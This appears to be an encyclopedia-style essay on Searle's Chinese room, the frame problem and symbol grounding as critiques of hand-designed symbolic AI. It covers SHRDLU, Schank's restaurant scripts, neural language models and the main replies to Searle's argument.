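# The Chinese room, the frame problem and symbol grounding as critiques of hand-designed representations in artificial intelligence

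## Artificial intelligence built from hand-written symbols

The Chinese room, the frame problem and the symbol grounding problem are three criticisms of an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) that dominated the field from the 1950s to the 1980s. Researchers wrote a machine's knowledge as symbols and rules, and the machine drew conclusions from them. A hand-designed representation is a symbol, fact, rule or category that a person chose and put into a program.

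The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. They meant the problem of stating in logic what an action changes without also stating everything it leaves unchanged (the narrow frame problem). In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published the Chinese room argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules for matching characters. Searle concluded that no machine understands anything merely by running a program. In a 1984 essay, the philosopher Daniel Dennett broadened the frame problem to ask how an agent that knows a great deal can use the relevant part in time and ignore the rest (the wide frame problem). In a 1990 paper, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a program's symbols could connect to what they stand for without relying on an outside interpreter. Such a connection is called grounding,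 and referential grounding is the kind that makes a representation about particular things in the world.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon set out a theory behind this approach in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). They described a kind of machine that they called a physical symbol system. It joins physical patterns, called symbols, into larger structures, called expressions, and has processes that create, copy, change and destroy expressions. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the machine can affect the object or behave in a way that depends on the object. The machine can *interpret* an expression if it designates a process that the machine can carry out. A symbol's shape does not limit what it can designate.

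Newell and Simon hypothesized that a physical symbol system, a machine that stores and manipulates symbols, has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" meant that any such system could show general intelligence if it were large enough and properly organized. "Necessary" meant that anything with general intelligence, including people, would turn out on analysis to be such a system. They presented this as an empirical claim that could be false, comparable to the germ theory of disease.

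They cited working programs as evidence of sufficiency. The first chess programs counted as successes if they made legal moves with some sign of a purpose, and within ten or fifteen years their successors were competing with serious amateurs. The evidence for necessity came from psychology, where researchers had written programs that modeled how people solve problems, partly from records of people thinking aloud. They also argued that no rival theory was specific enough to compete. This last argument was the most vulnerable because someone could always develop such a theory, as researchers later did with neural networks.

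The critics' complaints start near Newell and Simon's notion of designation. A symbol designates a thing if it lets the machine affect that thing or respond to it. In Newell and Simon's account of the history, symbols in formal logic had been meaningless tokens in a game. List processing, a programming technique of 1956, brought meaning back by letting one item in memory hold the address of another list. The address designates that list because it gives the machine access to it. This works well for things inside the computer, but a program with neither camera nor arm can affect or respond to a kettle in a kitchen only through the person at the keyboard.

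### A program with two facts and one rule

A very small invented program shows how the work divides between the machine and its programmer.

```
(ON KETTLE STOVE)
(HOT STOVE)
IF (ON x y) AND (HOT y) THEN (HOT x)
```

The program matches symbols by their shape. It takes the first condition of the rule, (ON x y), and searches its facts for a line that begins with ON. It finds (ON KETTLE STOVE), so it replaces x with KETTLE and y with STOVE. The second condition becomes (HOT STOVE), which is also among the facts. The program then adds the line (HOT KETTLE), and a person reading the screen learns that the kettle is hot.

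Nearly everything here came from the programmer. She chose the vocabulary, which limits what the program can represent. It has no token for water, so it can't represent the difference between an empty kettle and a full one. She wrote the facts after looking at a kitchen that the program has no contact with. She wrote the rule, which is only roughly true, since a kettle that someone set down a second ago is still cold. If she wants the program to reason about someone lifting the kettle's lid, she will also need a formula specifying that lifting the lid leaves the stove hot. A formula specifying that a given action does not change a given property is called a frame axiom. She also supplied the interpretation of the symbols, including that HOT means hot.

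If she now replaces ON, HOT, KETTLE and STOVE with G1, G2, G3 and G4 throughout, the program goes through the same steps and adds the line (G2 G3). The English words were for her benefit, and every step the program took depended only on syntax, which is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and not on semantics, which is what the symbols mean.

The program could also be about numbers, because its syntax doesn't tie it to kitchens. If ON means "is a multiple of", HOT means "is even", KETTLE is 12 and STOVE is 4, then the facts are that 12 is a multiple of 4 and that 4 is even. The rule is that any multiple of an even number is even, and the program correctly derives that 12 is even. The rule works better under this reading because it has no exceptions. A bigger program would be harder to reinterpret, since many more lines would have to be true together, but someone would still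 have to check them against kitchens or numbers.

The kettle program is a small symbol system. A symbol system combines tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes, and the system as a whole can be interpreted as meaning something. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) lists eight criteria for such a system.

### Intentionality, and meaning that comes from outside

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. Speaks (2007) gives everyday examples in *Intentionality*: a name is about its bearer, a blue stripe on a map is about a river, and the needle of a gas gauge is about the fuel in the tank. The word has no special connection with intending to do something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, it comes from the Latin *tendere* and suggests a mind aimed at things as a bow is aimed at a target. Franz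 Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. One puzzle he left is that a thought can be about something that does not exist, as when a reader loves Anna Karenina.

On the usual view, the gauge is about fuel because people built it to be read that way. Its meaning is *derived*, in that the gauge has it only because someone interprets it. A driver's belief that the tank is nearly empty seems different, because nobody has to interpret the belief for it to be about the tank. Meaning that a state has for the system itself is *intrinsic*. Speaks uses "original" for much the same idea, and Harnad contrasts intrinsic meaning with meaning that is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The kettle program's meaning seems entirely derived.

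Whether a better program could do more depends on where intrinsic meaning comes from, which is unsettled. Speaks reports that most recent theorists think something more basic must explain it. Candidates include the causes of an internal state, the conditions that accompanied it while the creature was learning, and its biological function. On some of these accounts, a machine whose internal states had the right causes or history might have intrinsic meaning. Searle instead looked to the causal powers of the brain, though he allowed that some other chemistry might have them too.

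### SHRDLU and scripts

The programs the critics had in mind were far more complex than three lines, but people had written them in the same way. One was SHRDLU, built by Terry Winograd at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, Winograd (1973) showed it conversing in typed English about toy blocks on a table and moving them on request with a simulated robot arm, displayed on a television screen. When the user told it to pick up a big red block, the program first found a place for the green block on top. When the user asked why it had done something, it looked up the goal that the action served. It could also use newly defined words. After the user defined a "steeple" as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, it built one.

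Winograd's program stored facts as lines such as (COLOR-OF B1 RED) and (SUPPORT B1 B2), and had a small procedure for each concept. To clear the top of a block, it checked whether the block supported anything, removed what it found, and checked again. When the user asked whether the table could pick up blocks, the program replied that it could not. It gave this answer because Winograd had marked "pick up" as needing an animate subject and "table" as inanimate, so the two labels did not match, though someone reading the transcript might credit the program with knowing what tables are like.

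Winograd warned that the surface of a program's output can be deceptive. He chose a tiny world because nobody could give a program everything that a person brings to a conversation. He also held that a concept's meaning depends on its connections with all the other concepts in the model. If those connections were all there is to meaning, a program's concepts could have plenty of meaning without any contact with a real block.

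Roger Schank, at Yale, worked on the knowledge that people use to follow ordinary stories. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) introduced the *script* and SAM, a program that used scripts. Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* defined a script as a predetermined chain of events that describes how a familiar situation normally goes, and printed one for restaurants. The restaurant script has roles (customer, waitress, chef, cashier) and four scenes, from entering to leaving. Each scene lists steps in a small code, with INGEST for eating and ATRANS for handing over food or money. Suppose a program with this script reads only that John went into a restaurant, ordered a hamburger and found it tasteless. The program matches each sentence to a step and fills in the steps between, so its record of the story includes John sitting down.

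Words such as "restaurant" and "diner" activate the script. Schank already saw that this needed limits, which someone also has to write. For example, a sentence about a delivery of fuel oil to a restaurant should not activate the script for eating a meal there.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) took Schank's work as his main example and added that the same arguments would apply to SHRDLU. Schank's programs could answer questions about a story even when the story didn't state the answer, such as whether a man ate his hamburger if it arrived burned to a crisp and he stormed out without paying. Searle accepted such programs as tools for studying the mind, but he objected to the claim that the machine literally understands the story. He wrote that its symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics", and that any intentionality they appear to have is in the minds of the programmers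 and users.

In *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, Dennett criticized a faction in AI, the "logicists", who wanted a single logical language for everything an agent knows. An "inference engine" would use this store of facts to deduce what to do. A robot nearing a cliff would retrieve facts about gravity, impact and damage, and deduce that it should stop. The hard part is finishing the deduction before the robot goes over the edge. The most extreme example of the approach was Douglas Lenat's Cyc, a project to write out by hand the millions of facts that an encyclopedia states or takes for granted, which was then estimated to require person-centuries of work. Dennett also defended AI in the same essay against philosophers who dismissed it without reading about it, and he called the frame problem AI's best contribution to philosophy.

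### Neural networks and language models

A neural network acquires its knowledge differently from a system built from hand-written symbols. It consists of simple units joined by weighted links. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues explain in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that each unit's activity depends on the sum of the activities of the units that feed into it, each multiplied by the weight of its link. If two units with activities 0.5 and 0.2 feed a third through links of weight 2 and −1, the sum is 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.8. The third unit usually applies a simple function to this sum and passes the result on.

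A network represents words, images and its own intermediate results as *vectors*, which are lists of numbers formed by the activities of a whole row of units. No single number in a vector has to stand for a particular concept, such as a kettle. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this use of vectors with SOAR, a well-known model of human thought that explicitly stores and manipulates symbols.

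A language model is a network that developers train to predict the next token, a token here being a word, part of a word or other symbol. Take the words "She put the kettle on the". The network turns them into vectors, combines the vectors through many layers of units, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose it gives "stove" a probability of 0.1, and "stove" is how the text in fact goes on. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 2.3. At a probability of 0.5 the error would be about 0.7. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for each weight *w*, how fast the error *E* would change with a small change in *w*, and the training program adjusts the weight accordingly:

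new *w* = old *w* − η × (∂*E*/∂*w*)

where η is a small step size. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens. To write text, the finished model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the end and runs again. Most current language models use a design called the transformer, in which information at one position in a text can direct the network's attention to another, so that "it" can draw on "kettle" several sentences back. Developers commonly train the models further to follow instructions and to work through problems in written steps.

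A *learned representation* is an internal state that got its role from training on data rather than from a person who wrote it. For example, a trained network may behave as though it had a rule that things on hot stoves get hot, even though nobody wrote one. The regularity lies in the network's weights. Harnad used a thermostat to distinguish having a rule from merely behaving in line with one. The thermostat turns the furnace on below 70 degrees, but the rule appears nowhere inside it. He classed the networks of his day as non-symbolic because their patterns of connections do not decompose and recombine according to a formal syntax.

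The contrast with the kettle program has limits. People still design the network and the learning procedure, and they supply the training text, in which other people have already used the words meaningfully. A network on an ordinary computer is also a program, and the machine does its arithmetic by explicit rules that depend only on the form of the digits. But no one specifies the role that each vector comes to play.

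Researchers still dispute whether such systems refute Newell and Simon. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn objected that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", and that the networks of the time did not guarantee this. Symbol systems do, because a program that can hold (ON KETTLE STOVE) can also hold (ON STOVE KETTLE). Griffiths and colleagues reply that today's language models rarely show such gaps, although a misspelling or a change of capitals can still alter their behavior unexpectedly. They conclude that the ability to combine ideas flexibly is no longer good evidence that human minds are symbolic. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) defends the original objection. A network might also come to implement a symbol system of its own during training. Griffiths and colleagues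 suspect that networks fall somewhere between doing this and having no symbols at all, so the hypothesis's claim that intelligence requires a symbol system now depends a good deal on what researchers find inside trained networks.

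## Searle's Chinese room argument and the replies to it

Searle set out to refute Newell and Simon's claim that computers could have exactly the same kind of cognition as people. He used the name *strong AI* for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that the program explains how people understand them too. He had no objection to *weak AI*, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. He tested strong AI by imagining that he was running a program himself and asking what he would understand.

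### The man in the room

Searle chose Schank's restaurant program, using a story about a man who is served a burned hamburger. He added a second story, in which the man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves the waitress a large tip. The program could answer that the man in this second story ate his hamburger.

Searle then imagines that he is in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and isn't confident he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles. The people outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first. They then give him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which Chinese characters to hand back in response to which others. He identifies the characters entirely by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the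 third questions. They call the characters he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.

They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any native speaker would. Searle supposes that he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside could tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. A reader would find his answers in both languages equally good, even though he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

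The English half of the story gives Searle a clear case of understanding to compare with the Chinese half. Critics had told him that understanding comes in degrees, and he agreed. He understood French less well than English, and German less well than French, but he understood no Chinese at all. He argued that the computer must not understand any either, since it has nothing that he lacks when he runs the program.

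Others before Searle had imagined people working through programs by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces the idea to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1948 described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that a person could follow without knowing how to play. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours doing small calculations and passing the results to their neighbors. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

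### The argument in premises

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the argument of the room roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for conversing in Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Much of the later debate is about what counts as the system that runs the program. Searle's conclusion follows if the system is Searle alone, but if it also includes the rulebook and the paper, his own failure to understand Chinese doesn't settle whether the system understands it.

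In 1984 Searle gave a shorter and more general version:

1. Programs are purely formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

The claim that syntax is not constitutive of semantics means that meaning doesn't consist in syntax, and the claim that it is not sufficient means that something could have the syntax without the meaning. The room is meant to be an example of such a thing, although *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* treats the gap between syntax and semantics as a simple logical truth. It does look like one for formulas on paper, because a logician lays down the symbols and the rules for combining them, and supplies an interpretation separately. The kettle program is an example, since it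 could equally be about even numbers.

By 1990 Searle had added the premise that brains cause minds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he concluded from it that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to those of brains. An artificial brain would therefore have to duplicate those powers, which it could not do just by running a program. He also concluded that human brains cannot produce minds solely by running a program.

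Searle's claim that any other system that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's doesn't identify which features of the brain are needed. Similarly, anything that flies has powers equal to a bird's in that respect, but an engineer can't learn from this whether wings need feathers. A supporter of strong AI could answer that the brain causes minds through its computational organization. To exclude that answer, Searle needs his separate argument that no program is sufficient for a mind, so the premise that brains cause minds adds nothing to the case against programs.

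Searle denied only that anything could think *solely* because it runs the right program. He held that people are machines that think, and that an artifact with neurons enough like ours could think too. He also allowed that a digital computer could think, in the sense that brains think and a brain fits some description as a computer running a program. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he rejected the view that a computer could not be conscious because it is made of transistors rather than neurons.

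Searle meant his argument to cover a very wide range of programs. He used Schank's work because he knew it best, but he wrote that nothing in the argument depended on the details of Schank's programs. The same reasoning would apply to any simulation of human mental phenomena on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The man in the room only has to carry out each step by attending to the shapes of the symbols, and he could do that just as well with a table of numbers produced by training as with a restaurant script written by a person. The argument was therefore never aimed only at hand-designed representations, and in 1990 Searle and the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland argued over whether neural networks escape it.

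### The systems reply

Searle had tried the example on AI researchers at several universities, and he answers six of their replies in his article. According to the reply he heard at Berkeley, the man doesn't understand the story, but the whole system does. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the ledger of rules, the scratch paper and the stored Chinese symbols.

Searle imagined that the man memorizes the rules and the symbols and does all the calculations in his head, so he can leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him. Searle argued that the man still understands no Chinese, so the system doesn't either.

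Memorizing is supposed to repair Searle's original argument, which goes from a premise about the man to a conclusion about the system. Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, points out that this form of reasoning is invalid, since a cleaner may never have sold pajamas to Korea although the company he works for has. Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument*, objects to a similar example of Copeland's, about a clerk and his organization's taxable assets, because the law creates companies to act in place of people, which is not true of a room. That difference is real, but it doesn't make Searle's inference valid. If a whole can understand only when the part doing the work understands, someone has to explain why. Copeland himself thinks that Schank's program produces no understanding, but that Searle has failed to prove it.

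Memorizing the rules closes this gap only if we also assume that when a person can't do something, no part of that person can do it. Copeland offers a counterexample in which AI researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex, without impairing any of his faculties. The program proves theorems of tense logic, a branch of logic that deals with time. The man watches the theorems go by on a screen but can't understand them, and he can't prove them even though a part of him can.

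If Searle replied that the man can prove the theorems despite sincerely denying it, he could no longer rely on the memorizing man's sincere denial that he understands Chinese, and the whole argument depends on that denial. Damper finds the kidnapping story wildly implausible, but it is no more implausible than a man memorizing a program for fluent Chinese, and a counterexample to a general principle needs only to be possible. Most of the commentators Damper discusses don't share Harnad's view that the memorizing case is decisive.

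Searle considered the reply that the memorizing man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, and answered that they are not even remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". This is a fair description of what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, but whether the Chinese subsystem knows more is the point in dispute, and Searle assumed the answer. He also accused his opponents of begging the question, with some justice. They credited the system with understanding mainly because it gave the right answers, and the example was meant to cast doubt on that test.

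He also worried that the systems reply would imply that minds are everywhere. At some level of description a stomach processes information, and an observer could treat its inputs and outputs as symbols. Searle later extended this to walls, arguing that some pattern in the movement of a wall's molecules matches the structure of a word-processing program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a good answer from the philosophers David Chalmers, Ned Block and John Haugeland. They argue that a thing doesn't run a program just because someone can match its states to the program afterward. It must also be true that the thing would have gone through the other appropriate states if the input had been different. A stomach doesn't meet this condition for a Chinese conversation program, because it wouldn't respond suitably to every question it might have been asked.

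Dennett and Searle argued about the systems reply again in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Dennett complained that Searle's phrase "bits of paper" made the system sound hardly different from a man alone. He suggested thinking instead of a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff, a system that might well have powers that none of its parts has. He added that a person can enjoy a pizza, although it would be foolish to look for the part of the person that enjoys it.

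Searle accepted the difference between the levels but wrote that it was irrelevant, because neither the man nor the larger system, whatever its size, has any way of attaching meaning to the symbols. This is a better argument than the memorizing case because it doesn't rely on a doubtful principle about persons and their parts. To answer it, his opponents must explain where the meaning comes from, and the size of the system doesn't explain that. But their failure to explain it would not prove that no program could attach meaning to its symbols.

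### The robot reply

Researchers at Yale replied to Searle's argument by proposing to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could move about, hammer nails and eat. Its symbols would then be connected to real hammers and hamburgers, unlike the symbols in the room.

Searle pointed out that people who make the robot reply concede that understanding is not only a matter of manipulating symbols, since they add causal relations with the outside world. This is right as an objection to strong AI in his strict sense, because if the same program fails to understand in a locked room but succeeds in a robot, running the program is not enough for understanding.

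Searle also argued that the robot would still understand nothing. Suppose the room is inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of the symbols the man gives out drive the motors in the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. To him, they are just more symbols. Searle concluded that the robot has no intentional states and moves about because of its wiring and its program.

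Searle again infers that the whole system doesn't understand because the man inside doesn't, and the inference is no safer than before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, and it answers that it sees the questioner. Asked the same question in English by telephone, the man inside might say that he sees the same four walls. If the robot destroyed much of Tokyo while he followed his notebooks, nobody would hold him guilty. These differences suggest that the man's ignorance is poor evidence about whether the robot has a mind, though they don't show that it has one.

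Jerry Fodor made a more direct objection in one of the 27 commentaries published with Searle's article. He agreed that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs, but he argued that a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have them. A little man sitting in the robot's head is presumably not the right connection, but that doesn't show that every connection would fail. Fodor conceded that nobody knew what the right ones were, so the robot reply was only an outline of a theory, which Harnad later tried to fill in. Searle has no argument against a completed version, because if a symbol's meaning depends on what causes it, what the man inside knows about the symbol doesn't affect that meaning.

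The philosopher Tim Crane thought that a man who followed the rules while also acting among Chinese people would soon work out what the symbols meant. He probably would, but Searle could answer that the man would be using abilities he already had, not ones the program had supplied.

### The brain simulator and combination replies

Researchers at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a program that would simulate every neuron firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker who hears a story and answers questions about it. The program would contain no restaurant script. They argued that anyone who denies that the machine understands the story must also deny that the speaker does.

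This program is very different from hand-written AI, because nobody has written knowledge about restaurants into it. Searle found this an odd suggestion from supporters of strong AI, who were supposed to believe that we can understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He answered with a new version of the room, in which the man operates a vast set of water pipes with a connection for every synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. The man looks up in an English rulebook which valves to turn, and the Chinese answers come out at the far end of the pipes. Searle wrote that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the man could if necessary carry out the whole process in his imagination.

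The pipes provide weaker evidence than the original room, where Searle could report on his own understanding. Here the reader has to judge from the outside that plumbing doesn't understand anything. The seventeenth-century philosopher Gottfried Leibniz invited a similar judgment when he imagined walking into a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding only parts that push one another. Someone walking around inside an enlarged brain wouldn't see any understanding either. Since brains do understand, failing to see understanding among the parts is not a reliable sign that it is absent.

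Searle argued that the pipes reproduce the formal structure of the neuron firings but not the brain's causal powers, in particular its power to produce intentional states. He called intentionality a biological phenomenon, and thought it as likely to depend on specific biochemistry as lactation or photosynthesis. No one expects a computer simulation of photosynthesis to make sugar, and Searle saw no more reason to expect a simulation of the brain to produce intentional states.

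But some simulations do the job of the thing they simulate. Damper, drawing on Copeland, describes an electronic controller for a car engine that simulates the mechanical system it replaced. It senses the state of the engine and adjusts the fuel mixture, and the engine runs. The controller needs sensors and outputs to do this, so the example again favors a robot over a room. The dispute is almost entirely about whether understanding is more like sugar or more like engine control, and I doubt that analogies can decide it.

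The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn challenged Searle with a case in which surgeons replace the cells of a person's brain, a few at a time, with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. Pylyshyn wrote that, on Searle's view, the person would probably go on speaking as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a patient called Otto, whose artificial neurons Searle himself operates by radio from the Chinese room. The rest of Otto's nervous system behaves as it used to, so Otto will go on insisting that he understands English. Searle can consistently reply that Otto is wrong, but this weakens his original argument, which took a man's sincere report about his own understanding as settling the question.

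The combination reply, from Berkeley and Stanford, combines the earlier replies by describing a robot that behaves just like a person and has a computer in its skull that simulates a whole human brain. Searle agreed that we would find it irresistible to credit this robot with intentionality, as long as we knew nothing more about it. Once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behavior, we would regard it as an ingenious mechanical dummy. He thought dogs and apes were different because we can see that they are made of much the same stuff as we are.

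Learning how a thing works can undo an inference from how it behaves. But a complete account of a person's neurons might also explain the person's behavior without mentioning beliefs, and nobody would conclude that the person had none. Discovering that a thing runs a program is a reason to stop believing it has a mind only for someone who already accepts that programs can't produce one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up Searle's attitude to combining the replies as "zero times three is naught". That would be fair if each reply were worth nothing. A supporter could instead hold that meaning needs both a brain's organization and a body's contact with the world, which would explain why neither is enough alone.

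### The other minds and many mansions replies

Another reply from Yale was that we know only from their behavior that other people understand Chinese, so if a computer passes the same tests, to be consistent we must say that it understands too. Searle answered briefly that the question is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. What he attributes can't be just computation and output, he argued, because those can exist without the mental state.

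Searle is right that evidence for a thing is different from the thing, as a fever is different from the infection it indicates. But his claim that computation and output can occur without understanding rests on the Chinese room thought experiment, so this answer is only as strong as that thought experiment. It also leaves open how we should decide in practice whether something understands. If visitors from another planet learned to speak our language, most people would credit them with understanding it well before anyone examined their biology. The psychologist Steven Pinker cites a science fiction story with the roles reversed, in which aliens refuse to believe that humans think once they discover that human heads are full of meat.

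Herbert Simon and his colleague Eisenstadt proposed a compromise in 2002. They accepted that Searle had refuted the claim that any program able to pass for human in conversation *necessarily* understands, but thought he had not refuted the claim that someone could build a computer that convincingly meets the ordinary criteria for understanding. They argued that some existing programs already met them. Searle would not have agreed about the programs, but the distinction is useful because behavior can be good evidence of understanding without guaranteeing it.

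The many mansions reply, from Berkeley, is that AI need not restrict itself to today's computers, and that engineers will eventually build devices with whatever causal processes intentionality requires. Searle had no real objection, and remarked only that this redefines AI as anything artificial that produces and explains cognition, whereas he had been attacking a precise thesis about computation. His answer works, and he conceded nothing by giving it, since he had never denied that people might one day build a thinking machine.

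### What the brain's causal powers are supposed to do

Searle's critics kept returning to the causal powers he attributed to brains. In the exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett distinguished what he called *control powers*. A program has none while it sits on a shelf, but when it runs on a computer with the right connections, it can control an oil refinery. According to Dennett, Searle had admitted in conversation that a computer could in principle duplicate all the control powers of a brain and so control everything a human body did, including what it said about its own thoughts and feelings. Searle still held that such a body might have no mind. Dennett asked what the missing powers could be, and where their physical effects would show up if not in behavior. He argued that anything with all the relevant causal powers of food is food, and that a device with all the brain's control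 powers would be a working brain.

In reply, Searle compared a steam locomotive with an electric one. Both can pull a train at the same speed over the same distance, but they work on different principles, so the same behavior need not have the same inner cause. He also denied that the brain's causal powers were mysterious. In his view, neurons cause conscious states, and those states are features of the brain at a higher level of description, much as the liquidity of water is a feature of many molecules together.

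The locomotive example does show that matching behavior doesn't prove matching internal workings. The comparison with water helps Searle less, because we can test whether something is liquid by pouring it, and physicists can explain why molecules that behave in certain ways make a liquid. Searle called it a testable, empirical fact that brains cause mental phenomena, but he gave no test that would distinguish a brain from a device with all the same control powers, and he didn't explain which properties of neurons matter. His position could still be true, but he assumed that the details of biology matter without showing that they do.

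Searle and Dennett also disagreed about human minds. Dennett held that all intentionality is derived. In his view, saying that a person believes something is a useful way of predicting their behavior, and there is no further intrinsic meaning for a machine to lack. Searle thought this absurd. In a later letter Dennett complained that Searle had not addressed any of his specific criticisms since 1982, and quoted Searle's demand to know which of the three premises Dennett rejected. Dennett's view of intentionality would require him to reject at least the premise that minds have contents, in Searle's sense of "contents".

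### Slowness and simplicity

Some critics think the Chinese room is persuasive because it is small and slow. A man with a rulebook and some paper doesn't seem able to hold a conversation. A real program for fluent Chinese would be enormous, and a person might need months to work out one answer by hand. Dennett argued in 1987 that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't find the relevant facts in time to protect itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is.

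The Churchlands illustrated the danger with a man who waves a magnet in a dark room. According to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces such waves, yet the room stays dark. It would be a mistake to conclude that Maxwell was wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pinker thinks Searle makes the same mistake by slowing computation down until people no longer recognize it as understanding, just as the waving hand produces waves too slow for anyone to see.

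The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees with Dennett about speed. If we met creatures that thought a thousand times faster than we do, he argues, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. That seems right, and it weakens Dennett's point as an objection to Searle, who was writing about understanding, not speed of thought. The magnet example is more damaging because it shows that a slow and simple version of a process can be a bad guide to the process. This should make readers less confident in their judgment about the room, but it gives no reason to believe that fast computation *is* understanding. Maxwell's theory explained how waves could be light, but nobody has a comparable theory of how the room could understand.

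Searle could stipulate that the man works as fast as necessary. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that this invites readers to identify with something that isn't human, because no human could memorize such a program and run it at conversational speed. Damper takes this up and argues that nobody, including Searle, knows what it would be like to be a man who had done so. He also recalls learning multiplication tables by rote and feeling, the more he used them, that he understood multiplication. He grants that a schoolchild, unlike the man in the room, has a teacher and knows what the exercise is for. Even so, it is not obvious that a person could work through so many rules and learn nothing.

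These doubts don't affect every program equally. A patient person could work through Schank's restaurant program by hand and would learn nothing about what the Chinese characters meant. In that case, the conclusion that the *man* doesn't understand is hard to reject. It becomes less certain as the imagined program grows from a few scripts to everything a fluent speaker might talk about, but Searle needed it to hold for programs of every size.

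### A second mind

According to the systems reply, the whole room understands Chinese. Some critics think this concedes too much, because a room is unlikely to have a mind. In a 1980 commentary, Marvin Minsky suggested instead that running the program might create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the room. This suggestion, which Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher also made in their commentary that year, is usually called the *virtual mind* reply. Video game characters are a rough comparison, since one console can run two characters with quite different abilities, and neither is the console.

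The philosopher David Cole developed the idea by asking what the Chinese conversation would contain. Searle's example has only questions about a restaurant, but a fluent speaker would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The program and its stored data would determine the room's answers, so they would not reflect Searle's own height, breakfast or opinions. Cole also imagined one program that answers in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories in each language, and denies in each that it knows the other. If there were understanding here, Cole argued, it would belong to two distinct minds, neither of which could be Searle's.

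Cole needs only the conditional claim that if any understanding the program produced would belong to someone other than Searle, we should expect Searle not to notice it, whether or not it exists. Differences between the answers don't establish that anyone is there to understand them, since a novelist can write dialogue for two characters with incompatible memories without creating two extra people. The physicist Roger Penrose found it very implausible that a person's calculations could produce some disembodied understanding that left no trace in that person's own consciousness, but Cole's claim doesn't require such understanding to exist. Memorizing the rules doesn't help Searle either. Cole and Block both thought that a man who had memorized them would be less like a single person who contains a system than like a case of multiple personality, and we could learn nothing about the other personality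 from the English speaker's ignorance.

Searle's remaining defense is the one he gave Dennett, that nobody has explained how the symbols would come to mean anything to this second mind. That defense has considerable force, but it does not depend on the example of the man in the room, which was supposed to be the reason for believing that the symbols would mean nothing.

### Whether a computer follows instructions

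Searle assumed that when he follows the English rules he is doing what a computer does. Patrick Hayes, who with McCarthy had named the frame problem, disagreed. In *Computers Don't Follow Instructions* (1993), Hayes compared a computer running machine code, its lowest level of program, to a mechanical loom. Holes in a card shift the loom's levers, and nothing in the loom reads the card. A person with a rulebook has to understand a sentence and then act on it, which is a different kind of process. Hayes concluded that Searle is not a computer when he simulates one. He added that even if Searle were one, he would be only the central processor, the circuit that carries out the individual steps, and no one ever supposed that the central processor understood Chinese.

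The remark about the processor is the systems reply again, as Hayes more or less acknowledged. The claim that Searle isn't running the program is new, and it would undercut his argument without raising the question of parts and wholes. Harnad objected in a published response that Searle goes through exactly the same code as the computer and produces the same answers. If that doesn't count as running the program, Hayes needs a principled criterion for what does, not one devised to exclude people like Searle. Otherwise it begins to look as if pattern matching produces a mind only when no mind is already doing the matching.

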